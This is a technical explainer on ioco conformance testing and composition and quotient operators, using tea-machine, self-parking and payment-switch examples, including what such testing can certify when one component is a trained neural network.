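# Conformance testing of learned components: what input/output relations and quotient operators can certify about a black-box AI module

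## How a black box is tested against a transition system

Conformance testing checks a device against a model of how it should behave. The tester can give the device inputs and observe its outputs but cannot look inside. The model is a diagram of states and the steps between them. Engineers use conformance testing on communication protocols, control software and the switches that pass card payments between shops and banks. A program usually derives the tests from the model, so the field is also called model-based testing.

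Testers call a device a black box when its insides are secret, or when they are visible but nobody understands them well. Neural networks are usually the second kind, because the owner can print out every number in the network and still not know what it will do. More and more systems contain a learned component like this, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer may want to certify the assembled system, which means using tests of the learned component and a model of everything else to justify the claim that the system meets its specification. One branch of conformance testing seems well suited to this. Part of it studies when components that pass their tests separately form a correct system, and part of it uses an operation called the quotient to compute what a missing component would have to do. Both parts build on the theory of testing a single device.

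### Transition systems and silence

A labelled transition system consists of states and labelled steps between them. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (Noroozi, Mousavi and Willemse, 2013) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, I, U, →, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and I and U are the sets of input and output labels, with no label in both. The arrow is the set of steps, each a triple of a state, a label and a next state. A step can also have the label τ, which marks an internal step that changes the state but that a tester cannot observe. For example, a payment switch may time out while waiting for the bank, and an outsider learns of this only from the cancellation that follows.

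The tester sees labels but not states. One visible sequence can leave the system in any of several states, because an internal step may or may not have happened and two steps out of the same state may carry the same label. The tester therefore tracks a set of possible states. For a visible sequence σ, "s after σ" is the set of all states reachable from s by σ, with any number of internal steps along the way. The "out" of a set of states is the set of outputs that at least one of them can produce.

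A state is quiescent if only inputs lead out of it, so the system produces no output until it receives an input. A state with an internal step still to take is not quiescent, even if the device has produced no output for some time. The theory treats the silence of a quiescent state as an output, written δ, and gives every such state a δ-step back to itself. A suspension trace is any sequence of inputs, outputs and δs that the system can go through, and Straces(s) is the set of all such traces. Noroozi and colleagues exclude from the start systems that could take internal steps forever, since these might produce neither an output nor a δ.

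### The ioco relation, on a tea machine

Jan Tretmans defined the relation called ioco, for input/output conformance, in 1996. With i for the implementation and s for the specification, it reads:

i **ioco** s if and only if, for every σ in Straces(s), out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

After any trace of the specification, the device may produce only outputs that the specification could produce at that point, with silence counted as an output. The device need not be able to produce all of them. The condition applies only after traces of the specification, so it doesn't restrict the device in situations the specification doesn't cover. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans, 2023) explains that leaving an output out of the model forbids it, while leaving an input out permits any behaviour after that input. Testers call leaving out inputs under-specification,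 and they like it because it keeps models small.

Noroozi and colleagues use a vending machine as their running example, and a faulty one at that. It sells tea for a one-euro coin. There is one input, the coin (c), and there are two outputs, tea (t) and a refund (r). After a coin the machine delivers tea, refunds the money or does nothing. The third possibility comes from an internal step that takes the machine back to its initial state, where it waits for a coin as if the first had never dropped. The sets that matter are short:

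- out(s after nothing) = {δ}
- out(s after c) = {t, r, δ}
- out(s after c·t) = {δ}

Suppose a real machine gives tea for every coin and ignores any further coins while the tea is on its way. It conforms because its only output after a coin is t, which is in the allowed set, and it is silent after the tea, as the specification requires. It never refunds a coin, but refunds are optional in the specification. A second machine delivers the tea and then also returns the coin. It fails because its output after c·t is r, where the specification allows only δ.

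A machine that accepts every coin and does nothing also conforms, because its output after c is δ, which the specification allows. Conformance to this specification therefore doesn't guarantee that a user will ever get tea. Noroozi and colleagues also consider a variant of the specification without the internal step back to the initial state. Silence after a coin is then no longer allowed, so the allowed set shrinks to {t, r} and the machine fails.

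A dead machine can fail the test only because δ, the symbol for quiescence, counts as an output. Without δ, its set of outputs would be empty, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, it would conform to every specification. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that quiescence is introduced to reject trivial implementations that never show any output.

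Even the stricter variant does not guarantee tea, because a machine that only ever refunds satisfies it. An ioco specification can forbid an output, and by forbidding δ it can require the device to produce some output. But where it allows several outputs, it cannot require any particular one. The relation therefore suits requirements of the form "never does this" much better than requirements of the form "is at least sometimes able to do that", a limitation that matters when the device is a safety component.

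### Inferring silence from a time-out

Nobody can observe δ directly, because a machine that has produced no tea for an hour might still produce some in the next minute. In practice, testers choose a time bound M and record δ if M passes with no output.

Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Quiescence*, give this practice a formal basis. They convert a transition system into a timed automaton, which is a transition system with clocks and with conditions on the clocks that say when a step is possible. One clock is enough here. It returns to zero at every visible action, outputs can occur only while it stands below M, and δ occurs at exactly M. The tester also sends inputs before M, there being no need to sit through a silence first. Brandán Briones and colleagues prove that, for any M greater than zero, a device conforms to a specification under ioco exactly when the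 timed version of the device conforms to the timed version of the specification under a timed counterpart of ioco. Timed and untimed tests also give the same verdicts. (Their model leaves out internal steps, and they name those as the next thing to add.)

Any M works in theory because the conversion applies to the device as well as to the specification, so the timed device delivers every output before M by construction. A real device might take longer. Suppose M is five seconds and the machine takes eight seconds to brew. The tester inserts a coin, records δ at five seconds, and then sees tea, giving the trace c·δ·t. As Noroozi and colleagues point out, an output cannot directly follow silence in a transition system, because a quiescent state can produce no output. The specification therefore has only δ after c·δ, and a good machine fails the test. A longer M avoids this mistake but makes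 every observation of silence slower.

The theorem does not show how to choose M. Brandán Briones and colleagues leave the choice to practitioners who know their domain, and suggest deriving M automatically from observed traces as a topic for later research. M is easier to choose for a device with a steady response time than for one that may compute for a tenth of a second or for several minutes, depending on the input.

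### Generating the tests

Tretmans supplied a procedure for deriving tests along with the relation. A test case is a finite tree of things to do and things that may happen, and each branch ends in the verdict pass or the verdict fail. To build one, the procedure keeps track of the set of states in which the specification might be at that moment. It begins with the states the specification can occupy before any visible action, and then makes one of three moves, as often as desired:

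- Stop, with the verdict pass.
- Send an input for which the specification has a step from at least one state in the current set, and replace the set by the states reachable through that input. The device may get in first with an output of its own, so the test also needs a branch for every output at this point. It has no branch for δ, because the tester is not waiting.
- Wait, and compare. If the device produces an output that the current set allows, or stays silent where silence is allowed, replace the set by the states that remain possible and carry on. If it produces anything else, stop with the verdict fail.

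In one such test for the tea machine, the tester starts by inserting a coin. If tea or a refund comes out before the coin is in, the machine fails, because the specification allows only silence at that stage. The tester then waits. If the machine gives a refund or stays silent, the test ends and the machine passes. If it gives tea, the tester waits again, and the machine passes if it stays silent but fails if it gives a refund or a second tea. The honest machine passes with the sequence coin, tea, silence, and the over-generous one fails with coin, tea, refund. The coin-swallower passes because it is silent after the coin, but it would fail at that point if the test came from the stricter variant.

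A testing tool can build the whole tree in advance, or it can make each move while the device is running and keep only the current set of states in memory. The second method has an advantage for large specifications, because a specification with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, and a tool that prepares for all of them beforehand will quickly run out of memory.

The second move still has a practical difficulty, because the tester and the device can send messages at the same time, and these can cross. In the payment switch that Noroozi and colleagues model, network delay can let an observer see the cancellation of a purchase before the purchase request. Brandán Briones and colleagues set such crossings aside and work with the trace as it was executed. That is reasonable for the theory, but a tester on a slow connection has to reconstruct that trace.

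### What a verdict proves

A set of tests is sound if a conforming device never fails any of them, and exhaustive if every non-conforming device fails at least one. Many authors, including Noroozi and colleagues, say "complete" instead of "exhaustive". Tretmans's procedure has both properties.

A test reaches the verdict fail only if, after a suspension trace σ of the specification s, the device gives an output that is not in out(s after σ). A device that can do this violates the definition of ioco. This makes the test sound, because a conforming device cannot fail it.

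The proof of exhaustiveness starts with a device that does not conform. By definition, the specification has a suspension trace σ after which the device can produce a forbidden output x. Because σ is finite, the procedure can build a test that sends the inputs in σ in order, waits wherever σ has an output or a silence, and waits once more at the end. The device passes if it leaves σ along another permitted path, and fails if x appears during the final wait.

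For each faulty device there is a test that can expose it, but the test depends on the device, which the tester does not know. Any finite collection of tests for the tea machine has a limit on how many coins a test inserts, say a thousand. A machine could accept the first thousand coins without responding, which the specification allows, and then deliver both tea and a refund on the next coin, which the specification forbids. It would pass every test in the collection without conforming. Exhaustive testing over all possible devices therefore takes infinitely many tests, because for any larger finite collection the fault could occur at a later coin.

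For a finite test suite to be complete, the tester has to rule out some faulty devices beforehand. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) adapts a traditional method for finite state machines and shows that a finite complete suite for ioco is possible within a predefined "fault domain", a stated class of candidate implementations, under certain assumptions about the specification and implementation. The key assumption is that when the device could either read an input or produce an output, and an input is already waiting in its queue, it produces no output. The tester can then handle each such conflict with two tests, one that sends nothing and records the outputs until the device stops producing them, and one that sends the input.

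A limit on the device's number of states also limits how long the tests need to be. Suppose the device has at most m states and the tester's bookkeeping can pass through k different sets of specification states. Together they have at most m × k combinations. The shortest route to a forbidden output never visits the same combination twice, so it takes at most m × k steps. With twenty device states and five sets, a device that can produce a forbidden output can do so within a hundred steps. The machine that waits for a thousand coins is consistent with this bound, because it needs about a thousand states to count them. But the limit of twenty is a claim about the inside of the box that tests cannot establish, so the tester has to get it from another source.

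Nondeterminism remains an obstacle even when the test suite is finite. Under the definition used by Brandán Briones and colleagues, a device fails a test if at least one of its possible traces leads to the verdict fail, but each execution shows only one trace. If the machine randomly returns the coin after one tea in a thousand, a tester who runs the right test a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To conclude from passing runs that the device passes the test, the tester must assume that repeating the test often enough will eventually produce every outcome the device is capable of. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* raises the same problem with earlier methods, which may produce complete suites but need an unbounded number of executions. Because ioco doesn't include probabilities, it provides no way to calculate how many repetitions would be enough.

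### The test hypothesis

So far, i has stood for a mathematical object, but the thing being tested is a physical device or a running program. The test hypothesis connects the two by assuming that the real system behaves like some transition system that accepts every input. Nobody has to know which transition system it is. Noroozi and colleagues, like most authors, state the hypothesis in a single sentence, but it combines several assumptions, and a learned component may well satisfy one and violate another.

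First, the device has states. What it can do next depends on its current state, and its past affects this only through that state.

The black box must also be input-enabled, which means that it accepts every input in every state, possibly after some internal steps. A vending machine that locks its coin slot while brewing tea is not input-enabled, but it would be if it took the coin and ignored it. Engineers can often make a device input-enabled by wrapping it in software that returns an error message for any input it would otherwise refuse. The specification must then allow that message as an output.

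The remaining assumption, that the device does not change during testing, is seldom stated because the notation already contains it. The same i occurs in every test, and every test begins in the initial state of i. The tester therefore needs a working reset and a device that stays the same between tests. Formally, the tester can treat a change such as a worn spring or a software update as part of the device's state, and so as a step in a larger diagram. But the reset does not undo the change, so it no longer leads back to the initial state of that diagram. Later tests then start from a different state than earlier ones, and their verdicts cannot be combined into a verdict on one system.

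The hypothesis allows systems with infinitely many states. Van Cuyck and colleagues allow countably many states and labels, and require only that there be no endless run of internal steps and that nondeterminism leave only finitely many possible states at any point. The ioco relation is defined for all such systems. Finiteness matters when a program has to compute and store sets of states, or when a tester wants a finite test suite to be exhaustive.

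ioco is usually applied to hand-written programs, but these definitions don't refer to training and can also be applied to learned components. What counts as state differs among three kinds of component. A feed-forward network passes each input through a fixed series of layers and retains nothing, so its output depends only on the latest input. There is hardly any state to explore, although the number of possible inputs is enormous if they are camera images. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers over from each input to the next, and this list is its state in the theory's ordinary sense, however many values it can take. A language model generates text one piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, based on the text it was given and the text it has written so far. This history serves as its state, and the tester resets the model by clearing the history.

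## A parking system whose parts pass and whose whole fails

Two devices can each conform to their specifications and still form a faulty system when connected. Van Cuyck and colleagues show this with a self-parking car. An obstacle sensor sends one of two messages, "safe" or "beep". A parking controller keeps parking the car as long as the sensor sends "safe". After a "beep", it stops the car and switches the sensor off.

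Both specifications leave out some inputs on purpose, which gives developers some freedom in handling them. For example, it hardly matters how the sensor responds to an obstacle once it is off, provided it doesn't beep. When the developers of the sensor and the controller use this freedom, both parts pass all their tests, but the assembled system fails.

### The obstacle that appears too late

To test the whole system, the tester needs a specification of the whole. The usual way to get one is parallel composition, written s ∥ e, which runs two transition systems side by side. A state of the composition is a pair, with one state from each part, and two rules govern the steps:

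- If only one part has a label, that part takes the step alone and the other stays where it is. Internal steps work the same way.
- If both parts have a label, they take the step at the same moment or not at all.

The two parts must not share an output label, so every output has exactly one sender. A message from one part to the other still counts as an output of the whole. The same operation combines the two specifications into a specification of the system, and the two devices into a model of the assembled car.

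Suppose the sensor sends "safe" and the controller moves to state B, in which it parks. Then a person steps behind the car. The sensor registers the obstacle (obs) and enters state 3, in which its specification lets it beep. The system is now in the pair B3, and the sensor beeps.

The controller's specification has no step for a beep in state B, so the developer could choose any reaction. This controller ignores the beep and stays in B, and the car keeps parking.

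The beep cannot happen in the composed specification. Both parts have the label, so both must take the step, but the controller's specification has no such step in B. The beep is therefore missing from the outputs allowed after safe·obs, and the test fails as soon as the sensor beeps. The system does have a fault, but the test fails at the wrong step, since the beep is correct and the danger is the parking that follows. The composed system also fails in other places where the only problem is that a specification omits a harmless message.

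The cause is that an input missing from a specification has two meanings. Under ioco, any behaviour may follow that input, but in parallel composition the step is impossible. Van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans found this conflict in 2003 and, in *Compositional Testing with IOCO*, reduced it to an example with a single label, x. One specification sends x twice, and the other receives it once. Their composition sends one x and then falls silent, because the second x has no receiver. A real receiver accepts every input, so the assembled devices send x twice and fail against the composed specification.

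### Specifying every input

Van der Bijl and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears when both specifications are input-enabled, meaning that every state accepts every input. In that case, if i₁ **ioco** s₁ and i₂ **ioco** s₂, then i₁ ∥ i₂ **ioco** s₁ ∥ s₂.

In outline, the proof starts with any output of the assembled devices. That output has one sender, which conforms, so the sender's specification allows it. The other specification has a step for every input, including this one, so the composed specification can produce the same output. Because every message always has a receiver, the whole is silent only when both parts are, and then both specifications allow silence too.

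The same condition makes a second operation safe. Hiding turns chosen outputs into internal steps, and engineers use it for messages that the user of the finished product cannot observe. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing*, show what goes wrong without the condition. In their drinks machine, a user interface passes orders to a drink maker. A customer who has ordered coffee can add milk until the interface passes the order on, and after that the specification omits the milk request. Once the engineer hides the passing of the order, a customer can't tell whether it has happened. The only output that the specification then allows after a coin, a coffee order and a milk request is coffee with milk. A machine that has already passed the order on may serve black coffee, and it fails. (Van Cuyck and colleagues keep such messages visible, partly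 because hiding them can create endless runs of internal steps.)

Few engineers want to write down a reaction to every input in every state, so van der Bijl and his co-authors have a program add the missing reactions. Their method, demonic completion, adds a chaos state in which every input, every output and silence are possible, and directs each missing input to it. This preserves the meaning of a missing input under ioco. The alternative, angelic completion, adds a step that ignores the input.

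Neither completion ensures that the car stops for a person behind it. After demonic completion, the controller's specification allows anything after a beep in state B, including more parking. The theorem now applies and the assembled system conforms, but the car still doesn't stop. After angelic completion, a beep leaves the specification in B, where parking is also allowed. Van Cuyck and colleagues note that devices could then pass every test without stopping for an obstacle.

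Demonic completion also makes specifications larger. The user interface of the drinks machine has 7 states and 9 transitions, which completion increases to 10 and 55. Daca and colleagues object mainly that completion hides poor specifications. For example, their completed machine may signal to the customer that the drink is ready without having served it.

Their own remedy, friendly composition, deletes parts of the composed specification instead of adding to it. It removes every input that could lead to a state where one part may send a message that the other does not specify. Conforming parts need no further testing together on the input sequences that remain, and engineers can use the deleted ones to find where the specifications are weak. This rule would remove at least the obstacle that appears after a "safe" message from the parking specification, so the remaining guarantee would hold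 only where nobody walks behind a car that has begun to park.

### Mutual acceptance

A completed specification leads to many useless tests, because a test that enters the chaos state can never fail. To avoid them, van der Bijl and colleagues defined the relation that testers now call uioco:

i **uioco** s if and only if, for every σ in Utraces(s), out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

uioco differs from ioco only in its set of traces. Utraces(s) contains the suspension traces of s in which the specification accepts each input in every state it might be in when that input arrives. For example, after the coffee order, the specification might be in a state that accepts the late milk request or in one that does not, so uioco doesn't test what follows that request. Conformance under uioco is equivalent to ioco conformance to the demonically completed specification, which makes it slightly weaker than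 ioco conformance to the original.

The parking system fails under uioco too. What van Cuyck and colleagues add is a condition on the two specifications that is weaker than input-enabledness. A specification s accepts a specification e if the following holds for every σ in Utraces(s ∥ e) and every pair of states (s′, e′) that the composition can reach by σ:

out(e′) ∩ I_s ⊆ in(s′)

Here I_s is the set of input labels of s, and in(s′) is the set of inputs that s specifies in state s′. In words, whenever e may send s a message, s specifies how to receive it. If each accepts the other, the two are mutually accepting, written s ⇋ e. The theorem of 2023 is then:

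If s ⇋ e, i_s **uioco** s and i_e **uioco** e, then i_s ∥ i_e **uioco** s ∥ e.

The parking specifications are not mutually accepting, and the trace safe·obs is a counterexample. To repair them, van Cuyck and his co-authors add steps to the controller's specification wherever the sensor might send a message that the specification doesn't cover. Most of these steps ignore the message. But the engineer has to decide how the car should respond to the beep in state B, and it should stop. Against the repaired specification, the old devices correctly fail when the car parks after safe·obs·beep. New devices that conform to the repaired specifications work together. The controller's specification can still omit any message that the sensor never sends in a given state.

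An engineer can find this problem before anyone builds a device, because mutual acceptance depends only on the specifications. The theorem does assume that the real connection between the devices behaves like ∥, with every channel working as modelled and nothing else influencing either part.

The theorem also helps locate faults. If the specifications are mutually accepting and the whole system fails, at least one part must fail its own test. If the failing trace ends in an output, the part that sent it is faulty. If the trace ends in a forbidden silence, the tester has to replay it on each part.

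The converse of the theorem is false, so a conforming system may contain a faulty part. Mutual acceptance ensures that parts can receive each other's messages, but not that they send any. Suppose the controller also sends the dashboard a steady signal that it is running, and the sensor stays silent when it should beep. Tested alone, the sensor fails because its specification forbids silence there. In the assembled car, the dashboard signal continues, so the tester never observes δ. The composed specification allows other outputs besides the beep at that point, and ioco and uioco cannot require a particular output, so the system passes even though the sensor never beeps.

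### Testing a part against its neighbour

The 2023 work defined mutual acceptance but gave no way to check it. *Testing Compositionality* (Van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans, 2024) gives three procedures for doing so, the third added in a July 2025 revision.

The first procedure checks the specifications by tracking the set of states that s might be in and the set that e might be in. For each pair of sets, it checks that every message one side may send can be received in every possible state of the other. It then follows all available labels to new pairs of sets until no new pairs appear. If every check passes, the resulting proof covers every pair of conforming devices. The procedure requires finitely many reachable states and labels, and large specifications may produce too many pairs to explore.

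The second procedure replaces this proof with tests. *Model-Based Testing of Environmental Conformance of Components* (Frantzen and Tretmans, 2007) introduced a relation called eco, for environmental conformance, which compares a device with the specification of its neighbour. The tester gives the device any inputs that might come from the neighbour or that come from elsewhere. The device fails if it sends the neighbour a message for which the neighbour's specification has no step. With the original parking specifications, the sensor fails as soon as it beeps after safe·obs, even if no controller exists yet.

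For two parts, this makes four sets of tests:

- the sensor against its own specification, under uioco
- the controller against its own specification, under uioco
- the sensor against the controller's specification, under eco
- the controller against the sensor's specification, under eco

If both devices conform in all four respects, the assembled system conforms to the composed specification. The specifications need not be mutually accepting, so they may permit a message that has no receiver, as long as these devices never send it. But an exhaustive test set for eco, like one for uioco, is usually infinite, so the tester can refute the eco premises but can't prove them.

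The third procedure saves time by running the two kinds of test on a device together and sending it only inputs that both specifications make possible. A device may therefore pass even though it would fail its own specification in another system. The procedure works only for specifications in which no input is specified in one possible state and missing in another.

The combined tests may also fail a system that technically conforms, and van Cuyck and colleagues chose this deliberately. They describe two parts whose specifications each begin by sending a message that the other is not ready to receive. The composed specification is stuck from the start and has no outputs, so two dead devices together conform to it, although each fails its own specification. The combined tests reject both devices. The example suggests, as they acknowledge, that the composition of the parts' specifications may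 be the wrong definition of a correct system.

The procedures also differ in how much retesting a later change requires. After a proof of mutual acceptance, a new version of one device needs only the tests against its own specification. With the four sets of tests, it also needs the eco tests against its neighbour's specification. With the combined procedure, the engineer repeats the combined tests for a changed device, but must repeat everything if either specification changes. Van Cuyck and his co-authors have proved the procedures correct but have not yet tried them in practical experiments.

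### A trained network as the sensor

Suppose the obstacle sensor is a feed-forward neural network that receives a camera image and produces either "safe" or "beep". With no experiments to draw on, applying the theorem to this sensor means reasoning from the definitions. Its premises then need quite different kinds of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence when the sensor is a network |
|---|---|
| No output label has two senders | The specifications alone |
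| The specifications are mutually accepting | The specifications alone |
| The sensor accepts every input | The construction of the network, which computes a result for any image of the right size |
| The controller conforms to its specification | Tests of the controller, and inspection of its code |
| The sensor conforms to its specification | Tests of the network |
| The connection behaves as modelled | Inspection and tests of the assembled car |

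Mutual acceptance is as easy to check as before, because its definition does not refer to the devices. The engineer can specify how the controller reacts to "safe" and "beep" in every state, which takes little work with two messages and a few states. The controller's behaviour is then specified for every sequence of outputs from the network. But if the network reports "safe" when a person is behind the car, a correct controller will still park.

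The theorem therefore depends heavily on the network's conformance, which is the hardest premise to test. The model represents an obstacle as a single input, obs, but the network receives one of an enormous number of images, and somebody has to decide which of them count as obstacles. Van Cuyck and colleagues say that practical use would require extending the theory to inputs that carry data. With a simple distance sensor, a tester can read the code, see that it treats every distance below one metre alike, and let a few tests stand for all of them. The tester has no such reason to expect a network to give the same answer for two images of obstacles, so even ten thousand correct beeps cover only a sample of the images that the model counts as one input.

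The connection also needs care. If the car's software shrinks or crops images differently from the test equipment, the network receives inputs that the tester never sent, even though the network and controller are unchanged.

The specification also leaves out some images, such as those with dense fog or mud on the lens. An engineer omits these inputs because nobody knows what the network will do with them, and uioco allows any behaviour after them. The network still outputs "safe" or "beep" for each one. With a hand-written sensor, a developer at least chooses what happens after an unspecified input, but nobody chooses the network's output, which is often arbitrary in practice because the images are unlike anything in the training data.

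Mutual acceptance does not prevent this, because it covers only messages between the two parts. The controller's specification shows which messages the controller may send, but no specification of the weather rules out fog. If the sensor's specification omits fog, the composed specification also allows anything after fog, so the assembled car can drive into a person and still conform, just as it could after demonic completion.

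The engineer can repair this gap as in the parking example, by adding the missing input and choosing a reaction to it, such as a beep for any image too dark to judge. This makes the requirement explicit, but the engineer must again rely on tests to claim that the network meets it.

The inputs missing from the specification also differ from those missing from the training data. The engineer who writes the specification can see what it omits, but nobody has written down what the training data omit. For example, a person lying on the ground is plainly an obstacle, so the specification requires a beep, but the training images may contain nobody in that position. If the network outputs "safe" for such an input, it doesn't conform, and a finite set of tests may well miss the failure.

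Retraining the network makes it a new device, so the engineer has to test it against the sensor's specification again, although the proof of mutual acceptance remains valid. An unchanged network can also cause a failure when it is moved to a different car. Van Cuyck and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed after engineers reused components from Ariane 4 without retesting them in their new surroundings. A long record of safe parking in the first car is weak evidence for the second. Because the converse of the theorem is false, the first car may have conformed despite a faulty sensor, and the second may depend on a beep that the sensor never sends.

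## A tea machine with one part missing: computing the specification of an unknown component

Each part of the parking system had its own specification. Engineers often have only one finished part and a specification of the whole product, and need to know what to require of the part they have yet to buy. Noroozi and colleagues study this problem on the tea machine. The specification s is the same as before, so after a coin the machine may serve tea, refund the coin or do nothing. The machine now has two parts, a money part and a drink part, and only the money part exists.

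After receiving a coin, the money part e either sends an "order" signal to the drink part or does nothing. The drink part can serve tea, and if something goes wrong it can send an "error" signal back. The money part ignores errors and never refunds the coin. Customers see coins, tea and refunds but not the two signals, so the model hides the signals.

The quotient, written s/e, is the specification of the missing part. With d for the drink part, an ideal quotient satisfies:

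d **ioco** s/e if and only if (**hide** {order, error} **in** d ∥ e) **ioco** s

A supplier who has this specification can test the drink part without connecting it to a money part, which helps when the existing one is expensive.

### A correct machine with a failing part

The left-to-right direction of the equivalence is the buyer's guarantee that the machine is correct if its drink part passes. Noroozi and colleagues call s decomposable for e if some specification of the drink part gives this guarantee and at least one drink part conforms to it. Without the second requirement, a specification that no device can meet would qualify, and the guarantee would be empty.

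The other direction concerns parts that fail. If every failing part also makes a faulty machine, s is strongly decomposable for e.

A small example shows the gap between the two properties. Let m be a specification under which the drink part answers an order with tea or with one error signal. Every drink part that conforms to m works with the money part. A drink part that sometimes sends "error" twice does not conform to m, because m has no step for the second error. But the money part ignores both errors and the customer can't see them, so the assembled machine still conforms to s. A buyer who relied on m would send back a usable part. Noroozi and colleagues give a second specification that allows repeated errors. Any drink part that fails this one makes the assembled machine faulty, provided the part never sends signals endlessly.

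### Building the quotient automaton

The specification m was a good guess. To compute one instead, Noroozi and colleagues first convert s and e into suspension automata, which are deterministic versions of the two models. Each state of a suspension automaton stands for a set of original states, and silence is an ordinary step labelled δ.

A state of the quotient is a set of pairs. Each pair records where s might stand and where the money part might stand, given what the drink part has seen and done. The construction starts from a single pair, with both models in their initial states. At every state it looks ahead over all the visible steps that the money part could take on its own and that s permits, since the drink part would not notice them. It then adds steps by these rules:

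- An input is added if it can arrive in at least one of the possible situations.
- A signal to the money part is added if the money part can receive it in at least one of them.
- A visible output is added only if s allows it in all of them.
- Silence is added only if s allows it in all of them.

The rules for visible outputs and silence are strict because the drink part can't distinguish the situations, so its behavior must be correct in all of them. A signal is hidden from the customer and can't violate s by itself.

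At the start, the money part may have done nothing, or it may have taken a coin but not yet sent an order. An order can arrive in the second situation, so the quotient gets an input step for it. Tea is allowed only after a coin, so the drink part must not serve it yet. Silence is allowed in both situations. The error signal is also allowed, because the money part accepts every input.

The order removes the doubt about the coin. The new state pairs s after a coin with the money part after a coin and an order, and there s allows tea. Continuing in this way gives:

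| What has happened at the drink part | Tea allowed? | Error signal allowed? | Silence allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order, tea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order, silence | No | No | Yes |

The last row needs an extra step because the rules so far would allow an error signal immediately after silence, which no transition system can produce. Noroozi and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of each state for use after δ and add no signals to that copy.

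Under these rules, a second error is as acceptable as the first, so the quotient now accepts the drink part that m rejected. It also accepts a drink part that never does anything, because s already accepted a machine that takes coins and gives nothing in return.

### When the construction works

Noroozi and colleagues prove that s is decomposable for e, with the quotient as the specification of the missing part, if the known part does not itself violate s and the quotient automaton is valid.

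A different money part, one that may refund the coin when it receives an error, breaks the first condition. The drink part could serve tea and then signal an error, and the customer would get both tea and a refund, which s forbids. The condition rules out this money part even though it would work with a drink part that never sends errors. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Noroozi and colleagues name relaxing it as future work.

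The quotient automaton is valid if it describes behavior that a real transition system could have and is strongly non-blocking. The first condition rules out, for example, an output directly after silence. The second requires every state to allow either silence or an externally visible output.

No permitted drink part can complete the stricter variant of the tea machine, which must not stay silent after a coin. The money part may take a coin and send no order, and the drink part then has no way to detect the coin. It must not stay silent, because the customer may have paid, and it must not serve tea, because the customer may not have paid. It can only send the error signal, and after one error it is in the same position again. To conform, it would have to send errors forever, and the theory excludes such devices. A drink part that could detect the coin itself would avoid this problem by serving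 tea whether or not an order came.

The quotient's size is a practical obstacle. If the specification s has n states and the known part e has m, their suspension automata can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ᵐ − 1 states. The quotient's states are sets of pairs of these states, and each set has a second copy for use after silence. With two states in s and three in e, there can be 3 × 7 = 21 pairs and up to 2 × (2²¹ − 1), or about 4.2 million, quotient states. Most of them may be unreachable, but this can't be assumed in advance.

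Noroozi and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that tests without building the quotient first. It keeps only the current set of pairs and updates it after each input, output or silence, much as a tester tracks the states of an ordinary specification.

Noroozi's *Improving Input-Output Conformance Testing Theories* shows that deciding ioco between two written models is PSPACE-complete in general, which in practice means intractable for large models, but takes only polynomial time when the specification is deterministic. A quotient automaton is deterministic, so if the supplier has a model of the drink part, that model can be checked against the quotient in time polynomial in their sizes. The computationally demanding step is computing the quotient.

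### Silence in the payment switch

The applied example is the payment switch (an electronic funds transfer switch). In the simplified model, the part that handles purchases exists, but the part that cancels them when the bank doesn't respond in time is missing. The only signal between the two parts is the time-out.

The time-out can reach the missing part once a purchase request has gone out, so the quotient's initial state has an input step for it. The specification of the switch allows a cancellation before the purchase request, after it, and after the bank has responded, because network delays can reorder the messages. The missing part may therefore send a cancellation at any moment. Silence is not allowed in the initial state, because the switch as a whole must send something.

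The quotient is valid, so the guarantee holds for parts that pass. But the obvious design for the missing part, which waits quietly for a time-out, fails at its first step. Nobody would notice this silence in the assembled switch, because the purchase part is about to send its request.

Noroozi and colleagues identify this masking as the main obstacle to strong decomposability. They prove that a decomposable specification is strongly decomposable, with the quotient as witness, if the known part accepts inputs only when it is quiescent. Since the known part must be able to accept every input from every state, this condition means it can always reach a quiescent state, so its outputs can't reliably hide a missing output from the other component. The purchase part in the switch doesn't meet the condition, because it accepts the bank's response while its own time-out is still pending.

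Beneš, Daca and colleagues change the rule for silence in *Complete Composition Operators for ioco-Testing Theory*. Their quotient lets the missing part stay silent wherever the specification allows silence or the known part is bound to send something. The missing part may therefore wait while a purchase request is pending. They also drop the requirement that the known part be harmless in advance. Where the known part could produce a forbidden output, they mark the state as inconsistent and delete the steps by which the missing part could lead to that state. For example, if the money part may refund after an error, the quotient bars the missing part from sending an error wherever that refund would be forbidden.

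The resulting quotient is complete, meaning that it exists whenever a suitable part does, whereas the earlier construction could miss one. If both models are already suspension automata, the quotient is at most exponentially larger than they are. Beneš and colleagues demonstrate the method on the alternating-bit protocol, in which a transmitter labels its messages 0 and 1 in turn and waits for the matching acknowledgement before sending the next. Given the specifications of the protocol and the transmitter, the method computes the receiver an engineer would probably have written by hand. This receiver waits for a 0, delivers the message, acknowledges 0, then does the same for 1.

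### The unknown-component problem

Computing a missing part is an older problem than ioco, and circuit designers and control engineers know it as the unknown-component problem or submodule construction. Villa (2015), in *Component-Based Design by Solving Language Equations*, surveys it. In this tradition a system is a language, meaning a set of finite sequences of events, and the unknown part X is the solution of a kind of inequality. With A for the known part, C for the specification and ⋄ for composition, the requirement is A ⋄ X ⊆ C. Yevtushenko, Villa and colleagues (2003), in *Sequential Synthesis by Language Equation Solving*, derive its largest solution in closed form:

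X = ¬(A ⋄ ¬C)

Here ¬ stands for all sequences not in the language. The formula rules out any sequence from the unknown part that the known part could complete into one that C forbids, and it permits everything else. One of their applications is a converter that lets two mismatched communication protocols work together.

Bauer, David and colleagues (2012) later put the same idea into axioms for specification theories in *Moving from Specifications to Contracts in Component-Based Design*. The quotient T/S, composed with the known part S, must meet the overall specification T, and every other specification that does so must refine T/S. In their simplest example, where specifications are sets of complete runs, the quotient is T ∪ ¬S, so it accepts a run if T allows it or S does not.

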